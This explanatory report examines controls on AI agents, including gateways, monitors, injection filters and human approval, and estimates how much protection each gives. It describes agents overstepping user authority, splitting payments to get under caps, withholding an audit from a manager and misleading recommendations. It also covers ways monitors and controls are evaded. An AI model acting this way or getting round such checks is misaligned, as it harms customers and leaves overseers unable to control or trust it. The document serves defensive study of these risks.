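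The toolkit can do more than the tutorial shows, including checking individual tool calls. However, Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes it as middleware that runs inside the application, without operating-system isolation. If a developer forgets to load any rules, the toolkit allows every action while the dashboard still lists the agent as governed. If an error occurs during a check, the toolkit refuses the action, which is safer. Microsoft recommends adding containers, network rules and access management beneath the toolkit. For the refund agent, the most useful such step would be to move the only payment key to a separate gateway.

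### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor can enforce only some kinds of rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows this for monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a rule. These monitors have no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances, so they can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite moment and nothing afterwards can repair it.

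Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, meaning that some bad thing never happens. Let *P* be the set of acceptable runs of the program, σ any run, and σ[..*i*] its first *i* steps. Then *P* is a safety property if

σ ∉ *P* ⇒ ∃*i* ∀τ: σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P*

In words, every unacceptable run begins with a stretch that no continuation τ can make acceptable. The rule "No refund above $500" meets this condition, because a run that includes a $900 refund has broken the rule whatever the agent does next.

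A monitor cannot enforce the rule "Every customer eventually gets the refund they are owed." However long a customer has waited, the agent might still pay tomorrow, so the monitor never has a point at which to step in. Adding a deadline would turn the rule into a safety property, but Schneider points out that monitors cannot enforce every safety property, and stopping an agent that has missed the deadline doesn't pay the customer.

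A monitor also cannot enforce a rule that the agent's messages reveal nothing about a secret file. Whether a message reveals something depends partly on what the agent would have written if the file had been different, and the monitor observes only what happened. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example, which forbids sending any message after reading a file. The monitor then needs to remember only whether the agent has read the file, but it also blocks harmless messages.

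Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), extended the theory to monitors that can suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. They proved that these monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, if every payment must eventually have a confirmation, the monitor can hold each payment until the confirmation arrives and then release both. The paper also requires the monitor to leave acceptable behaviour unchanged, since otherwise blocking everything would count as success.

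This extension is of limited use for agents. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates that must allow, block or replace each action before it takes effect, and proves that they can enforce strictly fewer rules than the monitors of 2005. For example, such a gate can't release a payment and then take it back if no confirmation comes. A gateway could hold the payment instead, but as *Kairos* notes, this stalls an agent that needs the reply to continue.

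Ray separates rules that a program can check exactly, such as a cap on transfers, from rules that depend on meaning, such as whether an email contains personal data. If every relevant action passes through the control, the theory gives roughly these results for the refund agent.

| Rule | Information needed | What an outside control can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above 100 euros | Amount in the call | The rule holds |
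| Refunds go only to the card that paid | Order record | The rule holds if the record is correct |
| No connection to unlisted addresses | Destination | The rule holds |
| At most 500 euros of refunds a day | Running total and a reliable clock | The rule holds |
| No outside message after reading customer data | Earlier calls | The rule holds, but harmless messages stop too |
| No personal data in emails | Meaning of the text | An error rate at best |
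| Replies to customers are true | Facts about the world | No guarantee |
| The outcome suits the customer | The customer's circumstances | No guarantee |
| The agent has good intentions | The model's reasoning | No guarantee |

Only probabilistic controls, such as classifiers and human reviewers, can attempt to enforce the rules near the bottom. The network rule checks only the destination, so a message sent to a listed address can still be harmful.

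### Fifty refunds of 99 euros

A gateway can enforce its rule perfectly and still allow a large loss. If the cap is 100 euros per refund, an agent can still issue 50 refunds of 99 euros in a day, a total of 4,950 euros. The AWS rule has this gap because it checks only the amount in the current call. The rule that no refund may exceed the price of the order has the same gap, since the agent could refund the same order twice.

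A daily limit of 500 euros closes the gap, but the gateway has to keep a running total *T* of the day's refunds and allow a new refund *r* only if *T* + *r* ≤ 500. Five refunds of 99 euros bring the total to 495, and the gateway refuses the sixth, which would bring it to 594. Microsoft calls its toolkit's policy engine "stateless", meaning it stores nothing between requests, so the owner would presumably have to store the total elsewhere and supply it with every call.

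To enforce a daily limit of 500 euros, the gateway must keep a reliable running total. If two refunds arrive together when the total is 400, and the gateway checks both before adding either, it can allow both and exceed the limit. It should therefore add each refund to the total before releasing the payment. Two copies of the gateway with separate totals would allow 1,000 euros a day. A limit that resets at midnight allows 1,000 euros within a few minutes, 500 just before midnight and 500 just after.

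The owner also has to decide whether to limit transfers to each recipient or by the whole agent. Ray's example sets a limit for each recipient, so an attacker with 50 accounts could still collect 25,000 euros a day under a limit of 500 euros each. A single limit for the whole agent prevents that, but an attacker who uses it up also blocks every legitimate refund until the next day. For an agent as busy as this one, the single limit would probably need to be well above 500 euros. It has to be higher than the total of legitimate refunds on a busy day, yet low enough that the company could afford to lose that amount, and for some businesses no limit meets both conditions.

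### Rules about whole sequences of actions

A daily total is a simple case of a rule that depends on what the agent has already done. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that most of the violations companies care about break rules of this kind. Reading a database and sending an email are each normal, but emailing an outsider just after reading confidential records may be a leak.

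The paper defines a policy as a function π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ), where *A* is the agent's identity, *P* the steps it has taken so far, *s*\* the step it proposes, and Σ a record shared by all the company's agents. The function returns the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that ignores *P* and Σ. The shared record matters when, for example, a bank must keep its advisers' information away from its traders. An advisory agent and a trading agent could break that rule together without either exceeding its own permissions.

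Kaptein and colleagues also distinguish an agent that consults the policy function voluntarily from a system in which no action can proceed without it. Only the second provides guarantees that anyone can verify. The setup in Microsoft's tutorial falls between the two, because the added code always performs the check but other programs can call the agent without going through that code.

The paper reports no experiments, and two of its three authors list the company Kyvvu as an affiliation. The paper combines several policies using *v* = 1 − ∏(1 − π<sub>*j*</sub>), which gives the probability of at least one violation only if violations of the different policies are independent. Two policies that both return 0.5 because of the same suspicious file produce a score of 0.75, even though there is only one concern. Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic so that an auditor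 can reproduce its scores, but this does not ensure that the scores are correct.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of the missing evidence for agents that run commands on a computer. Its monitor runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, observes what the command does, and keeps the results only if the policy allows them. The monitor also labels every file. For example, it allows an agent to upload a public report. If the agent then copies a confidential inventory over the report, the confidential label moves with the contents, and the monitor refuses the same upload command.

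The monitor cannot track exactly which data a program has copied. If a script reads one file and writes another, the monitor treats the second as containing information from the first, so it enforces a stricter rule than the owner wants, much as Schneider described. Sistla and colleagues tested the monitor on recorded runs of coding agents, 344 with attacks and 1,590 without. It blocked every attack they counted as in scope, with false-positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0% on the two benchmarks.

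That is a strong result for coding agents, but it would carry over poorly to the refund agent, which does most of its work through a database and a payment service. Sistla and colleagues excluded attacks that depend purely on meaning, as well as database queries and background programs, which the monitor can block but cannot follow in detail. They also proved several facts about their policy language, including that adding a permissive rule can never override a refusal. Those proofs assume that the monitor correctly translates each command into labelled actions, and they checked this step with randomly generated tests instead of a proof.

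### Fewer permissions or a new design

Some guarantees don't require monitoring the agent. If the payment service issues a key that can refund only the original card, the agent can't use it to send money to a stranger, however someone words an email. A sandbox similarly confines an agent's code to certain files and network addresses. Gateways are most useful when the same tool is safe with some inputs and dangerous with others. None of these controls changes how the agent mixes instructions with data.

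In CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, one model writes a short program from the trusted request before it has read any outside text. Another model, which has no tools, extracts facts from the untrusted material. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from, so a policy can block payment to an account number taken from a stranger's email. In a refund agent built this way, a customer's email could supply an order number but could not add a second payment to the program. But a customer who lied about a missing parcel might still get a refund.

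An owner cannot add CaMeL to a running agent. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that CaMeL requires separate planning and execution and its own interpreter for a subset of Python. The paper's alternative, TACIT, keeps an ordinary agent loop and completes tasks at rates comparable to CaMeL's, so later redesigns may be less drastic.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in an agent's data. CaMeL attempted each task three times with each of two models, for 48 runs per model. Without attacks, it completed 32 runs (67%) with GPT-5.2 and 34 (71%) with MiMo-v2.5 when its policy checks were off, and 18 (37.5%) with each model when they were on. The margins of error are more than 20 percentage points either way. CaMeL still kept instructions and data apart with the checks off,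 so the higher figures do not describe an unprotected agent.

The separation provided most of the protection against attacks. With the checks off, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs, and with the checks on, they succeeded in none of 588. On this benchmark, the checks removed a small remaining risk but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. However, the attacks were fairly easy for CaMeL to stop, because in about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the program for that task would never call.

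The same paper introduces a rival design, Randori, which lets the planning model approve certain uses of untrusted data in advance. With its checks always on, Randori completed 75% of the runs with GPT-5.2. Its developers had some interest in finding CaMeL too strict, but they also cite a third system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 tasks on another part of the benchmark with its policies off and 8 with them on. Attacks succeeded against Randori in 2 of 1,296 runs, both on a task that told the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specified, after the attacker had replaced the file. Tracking where data came from can't separate a false bill from a real one if the user has asked the agent to pay whatever the file specifies.

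For the refund agent, restricting what the payment key can do and capping total daily refunds seem the better first step, because they limit the loss immediately and don't require a new agent. The case for a redesign is stronger when an agent has so many tools that nobody can write sensible limits for all of them.

### Does anyone need to control the reasoning?

*Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, from the research firm Forrester, objects that companies control everything around an agent except the agent. It offers five tests. In one, an agent gets around a $1,000 limit by splitting a $5,000 payment into five transfers. In another, an agent opens 200 customer records one at a time and compiles a database that no employee may export. In a third, five agents each contact the same customer once a day, so each obeys a daily limit but the customer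 gets five messages. In a fourth, an agent withholds a supplier's failed audit from the manager who must approve the contract. In the last, an agent asked for the cheapest suitable cloud provider recommends one that costs 40% more because it is quicker to set up.

A gateway would catch the first three by keeping running totals of payments, records opened and messages to each customer. The message total must cover all five agents, but the gateway doesn't need access to the agents' reasoning. Forrester itself describes a fix of this kind, in which the system ties each payment to an invoice and accepts only one payment per invoice. It also concedes that denying credentials works when the damage requires a particular action that a system can refuse.

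*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes an architecture that deliberately governs actions and leaves the model's behaviour alone. It tries to block the effects of a planted instruction without having to detect the instruction. Tallam argues for its guarantees informally and has measured only the core of the policy engine, so there is little evidence yet of how the whole architecture would perform. But the approach has a long history. Anderson's panel assumed that some users were malicious and did not try to change that.

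Forrester's objection is also hardest to act on where it matters most, when a company buys an agent from a supplier. The company may have no access to the agent's code, prompts or reasoning, so controls on the agent's actions may be the only ones it can verify for itself.

The last two tests are harder to answer. In both the missing audit and the expensive recommendation, the problem is what the agent wrote, and every action along the way was permissible. A spending limit would cap the cost of a bad contract but would not make the advice honest. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that no current system reliably bridges the gap between making each action safe and making the whole task safe.

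Limiting the consequences is therefore enough when the harm can be counted and the company can tolerate the maximum. Refunds meet both conditions fairly well, but disclosures of confidential information often don't, since a single email can reveal a patient's diagnosis and no daily limit makes that acceptable. The refund agent can also cause harm through its replies to customers. If it wrongly tells a customer they have no right to a refund, no money moves, so the gateway has no payment to refuse.

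## How far can filters, monitors and human approval be relied on?

A fixed rule at the gateway can't judge whether an email contains a planted instruction or whether a customer deserves a refund. Companies leave such judgements to probabilistic controls. These include filters on what the agent reads, a second model that judges the agent's proposed actions, software that looks for unusual activity in the logs, and people who approve risky steps. These controls can reduce risk a great deal, but their usefulness depends on how often they make mistakes and how rare harmful actions are.

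### Why most alarms are false

A monitor's detection rate is the share of harmful actions it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful. Developers usually publish the detection and false-alarm rates, but precision matters most to the person who reads the alarms.

Suppose 10 of the refund agent's 10,000 daily tool calls are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day it catches 9 harmful calls, misses one, and flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless calls. The reviewer therefore gets about 109 alarms a day, of which 9 are real, so the precision is about 8%.

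If *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *dh* / (*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*))

Because *h* is so small, precision depends mainly on *f*. A monitor that caught all 10 harmful calls would have a precision of only 9%. Cutting the original monitor's false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise its precision to 47%. If the agent became safer, so that only one call a day was harmful, the original monitor's precision would fall below 1%.

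At five minutes per alarm, 109 alarms take about nine hours to review, more than one person's working day. Eleven of every twelve are false, so a reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 92% of the time. This makes it hard to stay attentive, and the company would see little sign of trouble until a real problem was dismissed and caused a loss.

### Filters on what the agent reads

An input filter scores each piece of incoming text on how closely it resembles a planted instruction. If the score is above a set threshold, the filter removes the text, holds it for review or adds a warning. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more legitimate email. A customer who writes "please ignore my last message and refund the other order" might well set off the filter.

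Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in early 2026, describes a filter of this kind. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and auto mode replaces the user's approval of each action with automatic checks. One of these checks, the filter, scans web pages, files and command output before the agent reads them. If something looks like an attack, the filter adds a warning and passes the text on, so the protection depends on the model heeding the warning.

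David C's December 2025 post for the NCSC, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains why the agency believes no product fully removes prompt injection. The post compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects something like a name. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending their own command and the text from the form to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, so prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated".

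He therefore advises designers to limit the consequences. One simple principle is that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. The refund agent would then have to lose access to the payment service whenever it reads a stranger's email, so its owner could no longer use it as they do now. He is particularly wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because attacks can be reworded endlessly, and of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend injection filters but expect input controls only to "partially mitigate" the common risks.

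A recent test looks much more encouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a contractor, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and that no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Counting only the 72 scenarios, the calculation used earlier for a record without failures puts the true success rate for attacks below about 4%. Counting all 720 attempts would lower that limit to about 0.4%, but the calculation assumes independent attempts, and ten runs of the same scenario are very similar.

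The test also provides little evidence about the filter itself, because the company's latest models resisted nearly every attack on their own. With permission checks off and no additional safeguards, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded. The attacks had been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and defences tend to perform worse in tests when attackers adapt to them. Simon Willison, a programmer who has long warned about prompt injection, would love to believe the result but asks for more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026).

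### A second model that judges each action

Auto mode's other check applies to the agent's actions before they run. Edits to files inside the user's project and actions that only read data are exempt. A second model, the classifier, evaluates everything else. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, so neither those explanations nor an attacker's text in a file or web page can directly influence its decision.

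The classifier has two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no check that is biased towards blocking. The second is slower and rechecks whatever the first flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

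With those rates, the classifier would raise about 48 alarms a day in the worked example, down from 109, but only 8 of them (17%) would be real. Auto mode also spares people most of the alarms. A blocked action goes back to the agent, which can look for a safer way to proceed, and a person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The 17% figure represents about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later, so it omits overeager actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A refund monitor could make the same mistake by treating a manager's message, "sort out this customer's complaint",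 as approval for a refund.

OpenAI uses a similar check for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, where no review was necessary. Without the reviewing model, people would have had to decide on the remaining 720. The model approved 713 of these and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

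The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. Real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure detection, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of the overeager actions. It refused 99.3% of injected actions in three categories, but 90.2% when the test also covered categories such as destructive deletion. The company considers most of the extra misses not serious enough to block. It also warns that its own testers misled the reviewer, and that the reviewer never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox.

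An outside test of auto mode found far worse results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those that exceeded the user's authority. One reason was that 37% of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the classifier does not check. Of the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 32% of the safe ones.

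Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose hard cases. That seems right. A refund agent that mostly gets clear requests may do about as well as Anthropic's employees did, while one that handles muddled complaints could do much worse. But an owner can't tell which figure applies without testing the monitor on the agent's own work.

### Unusual activity in the logs

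Anomaly detection flags unusual activity, so it doesn't need a description of each kind of harm. The software first learns the agent's normal behaviour from past logs, such as how many refunds the agent issues in an hour, how large they are and which services it contacts. The software then scores new activity by how far it departs from that baseline, and raises an alarm or pauses the agent when the score passes a threshold. The Australian guidance recommends this kind of monitoring.

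Software that flags unusual actions will often flag harmless ones and miss harmful ones that look ordinary. A product recall, for example, could legitimately triple refunds overnight, while a wrongful $40 refund looks just like a proper one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that an attacker using a trusted agent's identity can also look normal to such software. Detection is also useful only if somebody acts on the alarms in time, and Capital One missed the signs in its own logs for months.

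David C suggests also recording failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to succeed. This suits an added gateway, which already records the calls it refuses. Ten refusals in an hour from an agent that normally gets one a week would be worth investigating.

Some companies now use language models to read the logs. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's monitor had examined tens of millions of its internal coding sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. Many of these came from the company's deliberate tests. The monitor had flagged every incident that employees separately reported, which is reassuring, but employees can report only what they notice. The checks also took place after the agent had acted.

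OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the monitoring steps the company had in place by October 2026. Probes first read a model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation, before people respond. This order lets checks that use few resources cover everything, while those that use more cover only what looks suspicious. A company that rents its model from a supplier usually has no access to the model's internal activity, so it would have to start with the reviewing model.

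### How people handle approval requests

Anthropic reported in early 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission, and in August it reported 97%. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that automatically approves some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. To find out whether reviewers notice the dangerous requests, somebody has to know which requests are dangerous.

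In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and allowed only six of those that testers refused.

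The testers were working in a test environment, where a disaster would not have harmed them, so they were probably less careful than they would be with their own code. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in showing that its classifier does better than people. Still, the gap is very large, and people would have to be much more careful at work to close it. The fall within sessions is harder to dismiss because it compares testers under the same conditions.

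The company's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

People did better when they could understand what they were approving. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Every request described the action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved. Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of those that went beyond the task and allowed 94% of those the task required.

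Their choices varied a lot with the action. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Some of these approvals may not be mistakes, since a traveller might welcome the call. The experiment also had no attacker and put no real money or data at risk.

In a second group, a model handled the routine actions and asked people about the rest. It referred all seven excessive actions to them, and they approved 46% of these. A monitor that refers suspicious actions to a person therefore stops only those the person refuses. In the worked example, the monitor refers 9 of the 10 harmful calls to reviewers. They would stop about 5 a day if they refused 60% of those, as Yan's first group did, and about 1 if they refused 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did. Reviewers of refunds may do better or worse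 than either group, but the monitor's 90% is clearly not the detection rate of the monitor and reviewers together.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files and attributes 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. The reports only cover cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works.

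### Ben Green's objection, and a reply

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. The policies therefore, he argues, make it acceptable to adopt faulty systems without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

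Green wants institutions to take over much of this responsibility. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could go ahead. His argument predates today's agents, but policymakers still rely on the assumption he criticises. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes keeping a human in the loop as the safeguard that US policymakers are quickly adopting by default.

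The experiments with agents are fairly strong evidence of Green's first flaw. The second could easily arise in the refund example. If a clerk approves 300 refunds a day and one turns out to be fraudulent, the company can point to the clerk's name on the record and call the approval human error, even though nobody could properly examine 300 refunds in a day.

Defenders of human approval reply that it works if the choices are rare, easy to understand and reversible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Microsoft would send people only high-impact or uncertain actions, and that Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of reviewers who tire to argue that sending them more actions can make a system less safe. The model has not been tested on people, though the decline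 among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it.

Asking people for approval less often isn't enough to make their checks reliable. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers missed more than four fifths of the dangerous commands. In a third group of Yan's experiment, people first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data, and mostly chose "ask me". They then got about 11 requests each instead of 18, but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, more than either of the other groups. Setting the rules may have made them feel that the assistant was already under control, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it did.

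There is a better case for making approval requests easy to understand. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Some of those users must have wanted a different plan, but they had evidently read the one they rejected. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that requests also show whether the user could undo the action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests previewing an action's effects, but presents the benefit as a hypothesis for others to test.

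Human approval is safest when a mistake can be undone, but the Australian guidance asks for it mainly where actions have a high impact or are hard to reverse. The guidance is reasonable, since an agent shouldn't delete critical records on its own. The best response is to make more actions reversible before asking anyone to approve them. The experimental system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) does this for coding agents by rolling back any command that the approver blocks.

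The refund agent's owner could do something similar by delaying every refund above $200 for a day. If that left 20 refunds for a clerk to check, each request could show the order's price, earlier refunds to the same customer and the customer's own words. The clerk could cancel a bad refund before the money left. The owner could also insert a few refunds known to be wrong and count how many the clerk cancels. That would supply the evidence Green asks for, and would soon show if the clerk had stopped reading the requests.

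### What a measured rate can support

The published results for auto mode's action check differ widely, depending on the test.

| Source | Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Actions beyond the user's authority in ambiguous tasks | 81% |
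| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 commands also shown to human testers | 11% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after improvements | 7% |

Most of the variation in the table probably comes from the choice of cases. The classifier's error rate depends on what the agent and its attackers do, so no single row gives the true rate. Anthropic also changed the classifier during these months, which may explain some of the variation. In the work with Apollo, for example, it gave the classifier more information about the user's environment. The revised version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, including attacks Anthropic had never seen, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

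Testing the monitor on a fair sample of the refund agent's own work would support a claim that it reduces risk under those conditions. The owner could say that in October a named version of the monitor caught 90% of 500 test cases of stated kinds and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary calls. That result would justify keeping the monitor. The claim would no longer be well supported if the owner changed the model, connected a new tool or began serving customers who write in other languages.

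Even an accurate detection rate does not show which actions a monitor misses. A monitor that catches 90% of wrongful refunds may miss mostly small ones or mostly large ones. An attacker who finds one kind of request that gets through can repeat it, so the monitor may catch none of 100 wrongful refunds made that way. A cap on total refunds still limits the loss if it applies to every refund.

The developers of these systems accept this limit. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect model-based review to provide deterministic guarantees, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems. Given Anthropic's own experiment, how well that check works depends on the conditions in which people do it.

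## How much protection is left when coverage is partial or layers fail together?

A monitor that catches 90% of the wrongful refunds it examines catches none of those issued by the old script, because they never reach it. Detection rates apply only to the cases a control examines, so to estimate how much harm the control prevents, its owner also needs to know its coverage, the share of agents, actions or routes to harm that it reaches. Companies often respond to gaps and misses by adding more layers, but these help much less if they all fail on the same cases.

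### Where coverage goes missing

An owner may not know that an agent exists. Even a known agent may be able to bypass the control, and the control's rules may not cover the harm the agent causes.

Most companies would struggle to list all their agents. Brockway (2026), in *Inheriting the Receipts*, a post for the security consultancy TrustedSec, describes where the missing ones tend to be. Assistants the company bought openly are easy to find because they appear in purchasing records. But browser extensions rarely pass through the IT department, programmers install coding add-ons from personal accounts, and teams build their own agents without involving security staff. Software suppliers also build models into products the company already pays for and switch them on by default.

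Even after a company finds an agent inside software it bought, the agent's tool calls may run entirely on the supplier's servers, where the company's gateway can't receive them. Joe Logan, chief information officer of the software company iManage, argues in TechRadar's *Govern AI agents before they go rogue* that companies should search for every agent in use rather than rely on what teams report. Neither he nor Brockway gives figures, so their articles are more useful for deciding where to look than for estimating how many agents go unlisted.

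Direct keys like the old script's are the simplest route around a control on a known agent. Another is a sub-agent, which an agent calls on to do part of its work. If the sub-agent has its own payment key, the gateway never receives the request. Sending the request through the gateway may not be enough either, because, as Tallam points out, existing policy engines typically check only the most recent caller in a chain of delegation. Suppose a support agent may refund up to $50 and a payments agent up to $5,000. The support agent could ask the payments agent for a $900 refund, and the gateway would allow it because it applies the payments agent's limit. This can happen even with complete mediation, where every action passes through the gateway.

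The third gap is in the rules. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 fixed rules on three collections of actions that an agent might propose. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of the two collections that developers had used to improve them, one for tuning and the other for finding gaps to fill with new rules. They missed 53% in the third collection, which covered systems the rules did not target, such as cloud accounts and databases. Every action in the test reached the rules, so coverage would have been 100% if measured only by the share of actions checked.

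### How much harm remains

Let *c* be the share of potential harm that the control reaches, and *e* the share of that harm it prevents. The share of harm that remains is

1 − *ce*

With coverage *c* = 0.8 and effectiveness *e* = 0.95, 24% of the harm remains. A perfect control at the same coverage would still leave 20%, while raising coverage to 0.9 with the original control would leave 14.5%. In this example, halving the coverage gap prevents more harm than eliminating every mistake the control makes.

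The shares covered at the three levels multiply. If known agents account for 90% of the potential harm, covered routes account for 90% of that harm, and the rules address 90% of the harm on those routes, then *c* is only about 0.73. Each share must be measured in potential harm. A dashboard could correctly show that 99% of tool calls pass through the gateway while most of the money at risk moves through the other 1%.

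The formula also assumes that a blocked attempt is over. If the person behind it tries again by an uncovered route, some of the harm comes back, which criminologists call displacement. Let *d* be the share of blocked harm that returns in this way. The share that remains is then

1 − *ce*(1 − *d*)

If half of the blocked attempts succeed elsewhere, 62% of the harm remains, although the control still stops 95% of what it examines.

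Suppose wrongful refunds would cost $10,000 a month without controls, $8,000 through the refund agent and $2,000 through the old script. A gateway that stops 95% of the agent's wrongful refunds cuts the monthly loss to $2,400, with $400 still lost through the agent and $2,000 through the script. If half of the $7,600 it blocks is then refunded through the script instead, the monthly loss is $6,200. The gateway's records would look the same in both cases. If the owner revokes the script's key and sends its refunds through the gateway, the loss falls to about $500.

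The formula assumes that a blocked $40 refund returns as a $40 refund, but displacement can be worse than that. The script has no cap, so an attacker who gives up on the gateway and finds the script's key may take much more than they first tried to.

### Partial security on the internet

The internet's routing system shows how an incomplete upgrade can provide less protection than expected even when the new technology works. The internet's tens of thousands of separately run networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach and by what path. BGP has no built-in way to check these announcements, so a network can attract traffic meant for another network by announcing a false route.

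Engineers have developed two checks to add to BGP. Origin validation confirms that the network at the end of a path has permission to use the addresses. Path validation is more demanding and confirms that the path itself is real. In *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013) assumed that every network already validated origins and studied what path validation would add if only some networks adopted it.

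In each simulated attack on a map of 39,056 real networks, one network falsely claimed a direct link to the target. With origin validation alone, at least 60% of networks on average still sent their traffic to the target, because the false path was one step longer than the one the target announced and many networks prefer short paths.

The benefit of path validation depended heavily on how upgraded networks used it. They couldn't refuse all unvalidated routes without losing contact with networks that had not upgraded, so they had to decide whether to choose a validated route when it was longer or more expensive than an unvalidated one. In a survey of 100 network operators, 41% would consider security only after cost and path length, 20% would put it after cost but before length, and 10% would put it first. The rest did not answer.

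Lychev and colleagues found that path validation could add at most 15 percentage points to the 60% under the most popular policy, whichever networks adopted it. With half of all networks upgraded, it added about 24 points under the policy that puts security first and far less under the other two. Under those two policies, an upgraded network would abandon a safe route during an attack because the false route looked shorter or cheaper. Upgrading the 13 largest providers and the small networks that buy from them, about a fifth of all networks, improved those networks' protection by less than 0.2 points.

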